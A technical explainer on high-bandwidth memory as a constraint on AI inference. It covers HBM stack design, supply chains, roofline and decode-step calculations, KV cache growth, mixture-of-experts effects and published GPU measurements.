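# High-bandwidth memory supply as a constraint on AI inference capacity

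## What high-bandwidth memory is and what a running AI model keeps in it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside a processor. The chips are DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which servers and PCs now mostly use in the form of DDR5 modules. HBM stores data the same way as these modules, but a processor can read far more from it each second. Today HBM is used mainly in accelerators. An accelerator here means a processor for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, together with its HBM. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that all the leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, developed the first HBM in 2013, before the AI boom.

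### The stack and its link to the processor

The lowest layer of a stack is the base die (a die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer), a logic chip that passes signals between the processor and the memory above. With the newest generation, HBM4, Samsung moved the base die to a 4-nanometre process, the class of manufacturing that chipmakers use for advanced processors, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk at a yearly chip conference. Another 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies, all DRAM, sit on top of the base die, and the industry names the stack after their number, so a stack with 12 DRAM dies is called 12-high.

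Fine copper-filled holes called "through-silicon vias" run vertically through the dies and carry both data and power. SK Hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 of them in a part 12.8 mm long, 11 mm wide and 0.775 mm high, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The top of the part must be level with the top of the neighbouring processor, and 0.775 mm is the standard thickness of a silicon wafer. To add layers, a maker therefore has to thin the dies or narrow the gaps between them.

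The memory stacks also have to be connected to the processor. Each data connection needs its own wire, and a stack of the previous generation, HBM3E, has more than a thousand. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires packed that closely, so manufacturers mount the stacks and the processor together on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and the version from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is called CoWoS. According to Patel and colleagues, HBM has to sit directly against the processor's edge, and only two of the four edges are free because the other two carry links to the rest of the system. Designers therefore add capacity by stacking upward.

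A memory's bandwidth is the number of its data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire, and HBM gets its high bandwidth by having many wires. According to SK Hynix, an ordinary DRAM chip has 8 and a module of such chips has 64, while HBM started with 1,024. HBM4 has 2,048. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares an HBM4 stack with a DDR5 module, both running at 6.4 gigabits per second per wire. The module delivers 51 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and the stack delivers 1,638 GB/s, which is 32 times as much because the stack has 32 times as many wires.

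GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, has fewer wires than HBM but sends much faster signals over each one. The standard from JEDEC, the industry body for memory specifications, allows up to 192 GB/s per device, less than a tenth of what an HBM4 stack supplies. Sending fast signals over a longer path also uses more energy. HBM's wires are short and carry slower signals, and by Ma and Patterson's rough figures it delivers about 41 GB/s per watt, compared with 4 for DDR5. HBM has less capacity, though. Their DDR5 module holds 64 GB and draws 12 watts, while their HBM4 stack holds 48 GB and draws 40.

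### Generations of HBM and the accelerators that carry them

The table gives the highest bandwidth and capacity for one stack in each recent generation, as Ma and Patterson list them.

| Generation | Introduced | Data connections | Bandwidth per stack | Maximum capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB |
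| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB |

JEDEC's HBM4 standard allows 64 GB in a 16-high stack, but the stacks that went into mass production in early 2026 were 12-high and held at most 36 GB. In August 2026, SK Hynix's 16-high version was still in qualification, the testing that comes before volume sales. The 12-high stacks were faster than the standard requires. Samsung (2026) lists up to 3.3 terabytes per second (TB/s) for its HBM4, and Micron lists more than 2.8 TB/s, according to StorageReview's *Micron Begins Volume Production of HBM4, PCIe Gen6 SSD and 192GB SOCAMM2* (2026).

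An accelerator carries several memory stacks. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators, and these are its main models from the past few years, with figures from its pages on Blackwell chips and Rubin systems.

| Accelerator | Type of HBM | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | HBM3E | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
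| Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

The B300 and Rubin both have eight 36 GB stacks, so Rubin's memory improves only in bandwidth. Nvidia had earlier spoken of a higher bandwidth for Rubin, up to 22 TB/s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. A language model processes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and they are the same for every user. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 GB, according to the figures in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The weights stay in HBM for as long as the model is in service.

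When a programmer pastes in 4,000 tokens of code and asks the model to find a bug, the first phase, prefill, runs the whole prompt through the model in parallel. Each layer computes two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. It stores them in HBM as the KV cache. Prefill uses the processor efficiently because each weight read from memory is used for thousands of tokens at once, so its speed is usually limited by arithmetic.

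The model then writes its answer, a phase called decode. It can produce only one token at a time, since each depends on the one before. For every token, the processor reads the weights from HBM again, reads the entire KV cache, does a small amount of arithmetic with each number, and adds one more key and value to the cache for each layer. A 500-token answer therefore requires reading those 140 GB of weights 500 times. The arithmetic units are partly idle while the data arrives, so engineers call decode memory-bound. Because prefill and decode load the hardware differently, many operators run them on separate servers, as Ma and Patterson note.

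Reading 140 GB of weights to produce one token for one user is inefficient, so the server batches requests from many users and runs each decode step for all of them together. One reading of the weights then produces a token for every user in the batch. The processor must still read each user's KV cache, because each holds the history of a different conversation. Patel and Singh point out that attention, which uses the cache, therefore remains limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch.

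The cache grows with the length of the conversation. In Llama 3 70B each token adds about a third of a megabyte, so the programmer's 4,000 tokens take 1.3 GB, which is small compared with the weights. At 128,000 tokens the cache reaches 42.9 GB for a single user. Its size also depends heavily on the model's design. GPT-3, from 2020, kept separate keys and values for each of its many "attention heads", the parallel units that compare tokens. It would have needed 618 GB for 128,000 tokens, a length well beyond what it could handle. Llama's heads share keys and values in groups, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses them further.

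Long histories have nonetheless become normal. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that contexts, meaning everything the model is working from at once, regularly exceeded hundreds of thousands of tokens as models began to reason and act for longer stretches. Models doing research have contexts this long because they work from papers, code and their own earlier output.

### Capacity and bandwidth can run short separately

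HBM's capacity determines which weights and how many KV caches fit in memory, and its bandwidth determines how quickly the processor can read them. Each stack provides both, but a given job may run out of either one first.

A single B300 has about 268 GB of usable memory out of 288 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Llama 3 70B's weights, stored in 16 bits per number, leave 128 GB free, enough for about 95 conversations of 4,000 tokens or two of 128,000. Storing both the weights and the cache in 8 bits per number halves their size and raises the number of long conversations from two to nine, because the smaller weights also free up space. A count of accelerators alone is therefore a poor guide to how many AI systems can work at once, since that also depends on conversation length and the number of bits used.

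The largest models do not fit on one accelerator. At 8 bits each, a trillion weights take 1,000 GB, which requires at least four B300s before counting any KV cache. Operators split such models across many linked accelerators, and Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 with a total of 20.7 TB of HBM. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their weights for any one token. Mixtral 8×7B, a small early example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights per token, but all of them, listed by Patel and Singh at 93.4 GB, must stay in memory. This design reduces the bandwidth needed, at least for a single request, but not the capacity.

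Bandwidth can be the limit even when memory capacity is not. A lone user with a short prompt leaves much of a B300's memory unused but still waits while the chip reads the model's weights from memory at 8 TB/s. Rubin would serve that user more than twice as fast, though it would hold no more long conversations than the B300 does.

Nvidia's H200 shows roughly how memory bandwidth and capacity interact, because it has the H100's processor design with 43% more bandwidth and 76% more capacity. In its own test with Llama 2 70B, an older model of the same size, Nvidia reports 1.9 times the output. Faster reading alone would not explain that much. The larger batches are probably the reason, since the H200 ran 32 requests at a time and the H100 ran 8, so each pass through the weights served four times as many users. These are a vendor's preliminary figures for a favourable case, but in other cases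 too, extra capacity can increase output by letting more requests share each read of the weights.

### From wafer to accelerator

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Micron was the latecomer among Nvidia's suppliers. The analysis firm TechInsights found Micron's 12-high HBM3E when it took apart a B300 system (*High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*). The market researcher TrendForce expected SK Hynix to remain the largest supplier in the early phase of HBM4, according to I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition*. Chinese firms, led by the DRAM maker CXMT, were still working on older generations in 2025.

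HBM is made on the same kind of silicon wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM. The maker forms the memory cells, etches and fills the vertical connections, grinds the wafer thin and cuts it into dies. It then bonds the dies onto a base die and tests the finished stack before shipping it, since a bad stack found later would waste the expensive parts around it. A packaging company, usually TSMC, joins the good stacks to a processor on an interposer, and server makers build the resulting accelerators into racks. Memory makes up most of the silicon in the package. With eight 12-high HBM4 stacks, the total area of the memory dies can be more than eight times that of the GPU, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and a gigabyte of HBM takes considerably more wafer area than a gigabyte of DDR5.

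A delay at any step along this path delays the finished accelerator. The International Energy Agency, whose analysis Patel and Singh cite, found that HBM ran short in 2025 and expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Memory is not necessarily the tightest limit, since processor dies, packaging lines or electricity could be even scarcer. Patel and colleagues argue that model developers enlarge their models and contexts to fill whatever HBM each new accelerator brings, so memory is always the next bottleneck. If they are right, developers could relieve part of the pressure on memory by using smaller models and shorter contexts.

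## How memory limits token output in theory

A few figures on a data sheet are enough to estimate roughly how much text a given amount of HBM can produce. In each decode step, the processor reads data from memory and does arithmetic with it. Accelerators do both at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations (multiplications or additions) a processor performs for each byte it reads from memory. A language model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, and an 8-bit weight takes up one byte. Generating a token for a single user therefore has an arithmetic intensity of about 2 operations per byte with 8-bit weights, 1 with 16-bit weights, and 4 with 4-bit weights.

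The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, turns intensity into speed:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Attainable speed rises in a straight line with intensity until the ridge point, then stays flat. The ridge point equals peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. A job with lower intensity is memory-bound, and one with higher intensity is compute-bound. For 8-bit arithmetic, Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate ridge points of 591 operations per byte for Nvidia's H100, 412 for the H200 and 626 for Google's TPU v7.

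Decode for one user performs 2 operations per byte, far below all of these, and can use about 0.3% of an H100's arithmetic capacity. Prefill is well above them. A 4,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 8,000 operations per byte, because all its tokens share each reading of the weights. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research paper on a design for AI servers, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) estimate that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill in Alibaba's Qwen3 model. They add that prefill is also moving closer to being memory-bound in models that use only some of their weights for each token, because each weight then serves fewer of the prompt's tokens.

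Newer chips have widened the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. More recently, the B300 raised 4-bit arithmetic speed from the original Blackwell chip's 10 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) to 15, according to Nvidia, but its bandwidth stayed at 8 TB/s. The faster arithmetic helps prefill but does little for decode.

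### The time for one decode step

When decode is memory-bound, the length of a step depends only on how much the processor reads:

step time = (weights read + KV cache read) / memory bandwidth

The example model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token. It has the layout of Llama 3 70B and stores both its weights and its KV cache in 8 bits, so the weights occupy 70 GB. Each token adds 163,840 numbers to the cache (80 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers), or about 0.16 MB. A context of 100,000 tokens, which a coding agent might reach after reading several files, therefore has a cache of 16.4 GB. The accelerator has 288 GB of HBM, a bandwidth of 8 TB/s and a peak of 5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, so its ridge point is 625 operations per byte.

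A single user with an almost empty context waits 8.75 ms for each token, the time it takes to read 70 GB at 8 TB/s. That gives 114 tokens per second. At 100,000 tokens of context, the processor must read 86.4 GB per token, and the rate drops to 93 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token at that context length would take less than 0.1 ms.

The weights leave 218 GB free, enough for the caches of 13 such tasks. Each step reads the weights and all 13 caches once, 283 GB in total, which takes about 35 ms. Each task gets one token per step, or 28 tokens per second, and the accelerator as a whole produces about 367 tokens per second. The arithmetic units could finish the step's 5.2 trillion operations in about 1 ms, so they run at 3% of their peak.

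Two real accelerators match the example on paper. AMD lists 288 GB, 8 TB/s and 5 petaflops for its MI355X, and a comparison table from Wccftech gives the same figures for Nvidia's B300. Slightly less is available in practice. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B300, a server with eight of these GPUs, gives a total bandwidth of 62 TB/s, or 7.75 TB/s each. SemiAnalysis lists 268 GB of the B300's 288 GB as usable, and only that part can hold weights and caches. With these figures, 12 tasks fit instead of 13, with very little memory to spare, and total output falls to about 350 tokens per second.

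The example also shows that, for long tasks, capacity limits how many can be open at once, while bandwidth mainly determines their total output. Doubling the bandwidth would double the output of all 13 tasks. Doubling the capacity to 576 GB would make room for 30 tasks, but each step would then take 70 ms, so total output would rise by only 16%, to 427 tokens per second. Even unlimited capacity could not raise it above 488 tokens per second, because each token requires a separate read of a 16.4 GB cache.

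### Context length and batch size

Shorter contexts change the result a great deal. The table fills the same accelerator with tasks of three different lengths.

| Context per task | Tasks that fit | Time to read memory | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, each task | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,330 | 36 ms | 38 ms | 26 | 35,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 133 | 36 ms | 4.4 ms | 28 | 3,700 |
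| 100,000 tokens | 13 | 35 ms | 1.0 ms | 28 | 367 |

The reading time hardly changes, because the processor reads nearly the whole memory once per step in each case, but the number of tokens produced per step does. With 1,000-token contexts, the batch is so large that arithmetic takes slightly longer than reading, which makes the accelerator just compute-bound. Total output is about 95 times the output with long contexts. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from a Belgian chip research centre, describes the same difference from the user's side, where one chat barely loads a GPU but a few agents with long histories load it heavily.

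Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper for the research institute Epoch AI, gives a formula for the batch at which the time for reading the weights equals the time for arithmetic:

critical batch = bytes per weight × peak arithmetic speed / (2 × memory bandwidth)

In the example, this comes to 312 users. Up to that number, adding a user takes no extra time, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Beyond it, a larger batch slows output for every user without reducing the cost per token.

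However, the formula leaves out the time spent reading the cache, which matters even for short contexts. With 1,000 tokens per user, the model becomes compute-bound at about 1,090 users, because each user adds memory reading as well as arithmetic. At about 1,400 tokens, each additional user adds as much reading time as arithmetic time. Beyond that length, no batch size makes this model compute-bound on this accelerator, even with unlimited memory capacity.

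This follows from how few operations attention performs per byte of memory read. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads share each stored key and value, so the processor does 16 operations for each byte of 8-bit cache, far below the ridge point of 625, and batching does not raise this ratio. Erdil concludes that long-context decode is always memory-bound in models that share keys and values among groups of 4 to 12 heads. That range covers Llama and Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral. Groups would need around 100 heads for decode to stop being memory-bound.

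Mistral Large 2 needs about 36 GB of cache at 100,000 tokens of context. Erdil finds that reading this cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token and should cost about a sixth as much to run at low speed. Its design compresses the cache and does more arithmetic on what remains, and it can become compute-bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. So the rule that long contexts are memory-bound holds for only one family of designs.

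Yuan and Long estimate that an H100 needs 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy with a dense model in 4-bit weights. Their estimate counts only the weights, so it suits short chats but is much too optimistic for agents with long histories, at least for models with attention like Llama's. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2026) note in *TileLens* that memory capacity may also run out before the batch is large enough, because each added user enlarges the cache.

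### What mixture-of-experts models change

A mixture-of-experts model keeps most of its weights in separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For a single user, this reduces the memory bandwidth needed per token, but not the memory capacity. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B has 116 billion weights and uses about 5 billion per token, according to *Serving Intelligence*, a talk by Nvidia researcher Sankaralingam. At 8 bits per weight, the model would take up 116 GB of the example accelerator's memory, 46 GB more than the dense model. But serving one user with a short context would require reading only about 5 GB per token, so the memory could support 1,600 tokens per second, compared with 114 for the dense model.

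The saving in bandwidth shrinks as the batch grows, because different tokens go to different experts. Erdil estimates the share of experts that a step has to read as

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where b is the batch size and s is the total number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. The formula assumes that tokens choose experts independently and evenly. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and uses 8 of them, so s is 32. One user's token then requires 3% of the experts, 16 users require 40% between them, and 100 users require 96%. At 100 users the accelerators read almost the entire model in every step, yet each expert works on only about three tokens. In a dense model every weight would have worked on all 100.

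Yuan and Long call this the "MoE tax". For DeepSeek-R1, which has the same structure as V3, the tax is 32-fold, which raises the number of users needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy from 148 to about 4,700. A server with eight H100s cannot reach that number because it can hold the caches of only about 2,200 users at 32,000 tokens each. Spreading the experts over many accelerators and combining the traffic of thousands of users is the remedy. DeepSeek runs decode on groups of 144 GPUs with about two experts on each, and Yuan and Long put utilization there at 20–25% of peak arithmetic, compared with 0.6% on a single server.

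They also argue that batching a sparse model reduces memory traffic only for the weights that all tokens share, such as those for attention, and not for the expert weights. This is nearly right for their example of two users, whose tokens rarely choose the same experts. It cannot be right for thousands of users, because many of their tokens will use the same expert and can share a single read of its weights. The higher utilisation of the large clusters depends on this sharing.

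In Sankaralingam's figures, Llama 3 405B, a dense model, needs less memory than DeepSeek-V3 to serve a few users but more to serve many. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, Llama needs 406 GB for one user and 1,382 GB for 32, while DeepSeek-V3 needs 651 GB for one and 784 GB for 32. DeepSeek-V3 has a higher fixed memory requirement, but because its cache is compressed, each extra user adds only about 4 GB, compared with 31 GB for Llama.

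### Splitting a model across accelerators

The formulas so far suggest an easy way to speed up decode. If eight accelerators each hold an eighth of the weights, they can read them in an eighth of the time. But they then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time during which, in the simplest account, no one reads anything. The step time becomes

step time = delay for exchanges + the larger of (reading time) and (arithmetic time)

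Erdil builds a model of inference around this equation. Its simplest version assumes four exchanges per layer, or 320 per token for Llama 3 70B, and a delay per exchange that grows with the number of GPUs. With 16-bit weights and a short context, the model's highest speed is 234 tokens per second, on 26 H100s. Each token then takes about 4.3 ms, of which reading the weights takes 1.6 ms and the exchanges take 2.6 ms. Adding GPUs would increase the exchange time by more than it would reduce the reading time, and doubling the memory bandwidth would cut the total by only about a fifth.

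Erdil holds that for short contexts at high speed, network delay is a larger obstacle than memory, which is the clearest disagreement with the usual view that decode is simply memory-bound. Chips from the company Groq provide some evidence for this. They keep the model in fast memory on the processor itself and have up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth each, about 24 times that of an H100, yet in 2024 the fastest service on Groq's chips was only two to three times as fast as the fastest on Nvidia's. Ma and Patterson also name delay in the connections between chips as the second main problem of decode, after memory. They review recent trends in language models, including reasoning, long contexts and mixtures of experts, and find that nearly all of them strain memory. The exception is diffusion, a method that produces a whole output at once and then refines it, which mainly needs more arithmetic. Their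 argument is qualitative, however, and they do not estimate how much speed each improvement would bring.

Sankaralingam's talk presents Liminal, a model with much the same inputs as Erdil's: memory capacity, bandwidth, arithmetic speed and communication delay. Liminal estimates the highest performance that well-tuned hardware could reach, and its results are far higher than Erdil's. For a single user of Llama 3 70B with a 128,000-token context, it gives 381 tokens per second on 8 GPUs and about 2,100 on 128.

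Most of the difference comes from how long chips take to exchange data. At 2,100 tokens per second, each of the model's 80 layers has about 6 microseconds for all its work, including reading memory. In the fuller version of Erdil's model, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and each layer needs four. Erdil took this delay from Nvidia's standard communication software, while Sankaralingam assumes a fast switch and careful tuning. Erdil's figures are therefore probably closer to what services achieved on H100s, while Sankaralingam's better indicate what engineers could still gain. Both find that once bandwidth is high enough, the delay between chips becomes the limit.

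Despite both results, bandwidth still matters for an operator who wants the most output from a fixed number of chips. That operator accepts slower service and fills the memory with tasks, so each step takes longer and the exchanges take up a smaller share of it. Liminal's total for DeepSeek-V3 rises from about 1,800 tokens per second on 8 GPUs to 114,000 on 128, a 63-fold gain from 16 times the hardware, because the 8 GPUs have little memory left after loading the weights, while the 128 can use nearly all of theirs for caches. Llama 3 70B takes up less memory, so its total rises only 17-fold.

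### Whether capacity or bandwidth runs out first

Erdil argues that capacity seldom limits efficient inference on Nvidia's hardware. An H100 needs about 24 ms to read its 80 GB once. If a dense model has to deliver more than about 41 tokens per second to each user, the processor can't read all of the memory in each step, so more capacity wouldn't help. Sankaralingam's talk shows a similar limit for eight models on 128 GPUs. When the memory is full, every model runs at 42 tokens per second per user, whatever its size, because the hardware can read its whole memory only 42 times per second.

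The threshold, bandwidth divided by capacity, is 34 tokens per second for the H200, 28 for the B300 and 67 for Rubin. Requiring 50 tokens per second per task would cut the number of tasks on the B300 in the running example from 13 to 5 and leave 136 GB of its memory empty. Rubin, with the same capacity and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth, could run all 13 tasks at 68 tokens per second, so capacity would again be the limit. Erdil's conclusion was reasonable for the H100 but looks weaker for the newest generation.

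How much memory limits output also depends on how much customers value speed. Erdil found that the prices and speeds of commercial services in 2024 made sense only if customers valued speed highly. In Erdil's model, the efficient arrangement for Llama 3 70B serves 136 requests at 107 tokens per second on seven H100s. People waiting for an answer may well pay for that speed. An agent that works overnight could run at 20 or 30 tokens per second, and its operator would then fill the memory and want more.

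Mixture-of-experts models further weaken Erdil's argument, which assumes that the processor reads every stored byte in every step. With a small batch, most experts go unread, so they take up memory capacity without using bandwidth. Insufficient capacity can also prevent a model from running. Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, needs about 970 GB, and in Liminal it does not fit on 8 GPUs.

Yuan and Long take the case for capacity furthest, arguing that operators with few users should give up HBM and its bandwidth for a large amount of ordinary memory. Their example is the HTX-301, an accelerator from the Taiwanese company Skymizer. One card with 512 GB of DDR5 and 819 GB/s of bandwidth can hold DeepSeek-R1 in 4-bit weights, and they estimate that it would give a single user 16 tokens per second. The paper reads as a case for this product, and Yuan and Long thank Skymizer's chief executive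 and another manager for help with the card's prices and capabilities. Its cost figures still provide a useful bound. A server of four smaller HTX-301 cards produces a million tokens for about $12, compared with $21 on a server of eight H100s at 16 users and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 H100s. For the largest operators, who buy most of the HBM, giving it up would make each token about 45 times as expensive. Ordinary memory might replace HBM in some small installations, but on these figures it would not relieve the main demand.

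### What the formulas leave out

These calculations give upper limits. Real systems fall short of them, and only measurement can determine by how much. Erdil allows for some of this shortfall by assuming that an H100 sustains 75% of its listed bandwidth and 70% of its arithmetic speed. At 75% of listed bandwidth, each of the 13 tasks in the example would get 21 tokens per second instead of 28. Yuan and Long expect the HTX-301 to fall further below its memory limit. Reading 18.5 GB per token at 819 GB/s would allow 44 tokens per second, but they estimate 16.

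A limit also applies only to a particular way of generating text. The step-time formula assumes that each pass through the weights yields one token per user. Erdil compared the theoretical model with commercial services and found that the leading provider of Llama 3 70B was faster for its price than the theoretical model allowed, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil infers that the provider must have used a method such as speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. In the theoretical model, this can double a large language model's speed at the same cost per token. Software can therefore raise output without new memory, and a limit calculated for one method may not hold a year later.

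The example also simplifies real work by giving all 13 tasks the same length and having each one need a token at every step. In practice, a research agent spends part of its time waiting for code to run or a search to return, and meanwhile its cache either sits unused in HBM or has to be moved out and back. This makes capacity more important relative to bandwidth than the formulas imply, though by how much depends on how long agents wait. Contexts also grow during a task, so an operator who admits 13 tasks at 50,000 tokens may have to remove some of them later.

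This kind of calculation also cannot show that HBM limits the number of accelerators produced, because it assumes the accelerator has already been built. The example chip leaves 97% of its arithmetic capacity idle on long tasks, but if factories were short of advanced packaging rather than memory, more HBM would not increase the number of chips they could make.

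## What experiments on running models show about memory limits

In tests on four Nvidia GPUs, Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, found that decode speed for one user rose much less than memory bandwidth did. If decode speed depended only on reading memory, a chip with ten times the bandwidth would generate text about ten times as fast.

### One request at a time

Chen ran three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, one request at a time, with contexts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. For each of 44 combinations of model, GPU and context, Chen compared the median time of 30 decode steps with the time needed to read the weights and KV cache once at the GPU's full listed bandwidth. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context.

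| GPU | Listed bandwidth | Time to read weights and cache | Measured time per token | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.30 TB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 0.86 TB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% |
| A100 | 2.04 TB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 has more than twice the bandwidth of the L40S but was hardly faster.

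Chen suspected that the server's CPU was delaying GPUs with fast memory. A GPU carries out each decode step as a series of small programs called kernels, about 280 per token for this model, and the CPU has to start each one. On slow memory, the GPU is still reading when the next start command arrives, so the delay adds almost no time. On fast memory, the GPU finishes early and waits. Chen tested this with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole series once and replays it, and decided in advance to reject the explanation if the H100 gained less than about 15% or the L4 gained more than that. Over ten fresh sessions, the H100 became 26% faster, going from 14.8 to 11.8 ms per token, and the L4 became 3% faster.

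The test supports a weaker claim than Chen's conclusion that this overhead is the binding constraint on the H100. In those ten sessions, the H100 was about 10 ms slower per token than its memory would allow, and CUDA Graphs removed 3 ms of that. The chip still reached only about 39% of its peak bandwidth. Attention doesn't explain the rest of the delay, at least for short contexts. The default attention code needed only 1.2 ms per token, and the five other versions Chen tried were all slower.

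Much of the missing time probably comes from the software. Chen used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is not a dedicated serving engine. In one H100 run with four requests of 16,384 tokens each, memory use peaked at 79 GB, although the weights and caches should have needed about 19 GB. The library was presumably making large temporary copies.

In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran vLLM, an open-source serving engine, on a version of the H100 with 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth. With one request and about 8,000 tokens of context, Llama 3 8B took 5.5 ms per token, compared with Chen's 18.3 ms for the nearly identical Llama 3.1 8B. Reading the 17 GB of weights and cache at 3.9 TB/s takes 4.4 ms, so by Chen's measure this H100 reached about 80% of its peak bandwidth, the same as the L4. Two larger dense models gave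 about the same result. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, reached only about 40%, perhaps because each read is short and fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

For dense models, the step-time formula is off by only about a quarter on an H100 with good software. Chen's result is better evidence about fixed delays, which will matter more as memory gets faster. Rubin could read Chen's 7-billion-weight model in 0.8 ms, which is less than the 3 ms of overhead that CUDA Graphs removed on the H100. Fixed delays take up a smaller share of the step time in larger models, because their weights take longer to read.

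Software matters even more once the server can combine requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered 256 school maths questions on one H100. The Hugging Face library produced 24 tokens per second when it handled one question at a time and 654 in batches of 32. With vLLM managing the batch, the same chip produced 13,392 tokens per second. Tests that compare the memory of two chips therefore need to run the same software on both, preferably software that is efficient.

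### Many requests at once

Siavashi and colleagues read the H100's hardware counters while it served between one and eight requests. During decode, the matrix multiplications that use the weights ran the memory at about 64% of peak and the arithmetic units at 8%, compared with 92% for the arithmetic units in prefill. The 8% overstates the useful work. An H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, but each request supplies only one row in decode, so the chip fills the rest of the block with zeros and the counter includes this padding as work. For one such multiplication with a single request, useful arithmetic was about 0.1% of peak.

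Batching 32 requests raised the arithmetic figure for the 14-billion-weight Qwen3-14B from about 12% to 72%, though half of each block was still padding. Batching moved the multiplications with the weights closer to the compute limit and made attention more important, as it now took slightly more time than those multiplications.

In large batches, output stops growing in proportion to the batch. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to limited memory bandwidth, based on tests of four small models on an H100. With OPT-2.7B, an older model from Meta, 256 requests gave only 34 times the output of one. Many engineers had taken this kind of slowdown as a sign that the arithmetic units were full, but in this test they were far from full. During attention, the chip read 1.5 to 1.6 TB/s out of a possible 1.63 and spent more than half its cycles waiting for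 data.

The same team then repeated the work with newer models in *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026). They found that attention in Mistral-7B performed about 4 operations per byte, regardless of the number or length of requests. Going from 4 to 258 requests raised its use of memory bandwidth from 28% to 92%, but attention never exceeded 6 trillion operations per second on a chip rated at 989 trillion. Theory predicts this constant ratio for a model in which four attention heads share each 16-bit key and value, so the result fairly directly confirms that batching cannot stop memory bandwidth from limiting attention.

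Two details slightly weaken the case. The H100s in these tests had about half the memory bandwidth of the standard version, so they would hit the memory limit sooner. Some of the lost output in the earlier study was also unrelated to memory. With the smallest model, OPT-1.3B, the GPU sat idle for up to 30% of the time while the CPU prepared the next step. Running two copies of that model at once on one GPU used this idle time and raised output by 34% over a single copy with the largest possible batch.

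Capacity was a separate limit. OPT-1.3B reached almost its full output with 40% of the available cache space, so more capacity would not have helped it. Llama 2 13B used all its space while its output was still rising, and most models now in service are larger than Llama 2 13B. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B on an 80 GB H100. The model's weights take about 64 GB and a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 2 GB, so at most eight conversations fit. Larger batches raised output a great deal with little added delay, but the researchers had to cut the model to eight layers to make room for them.

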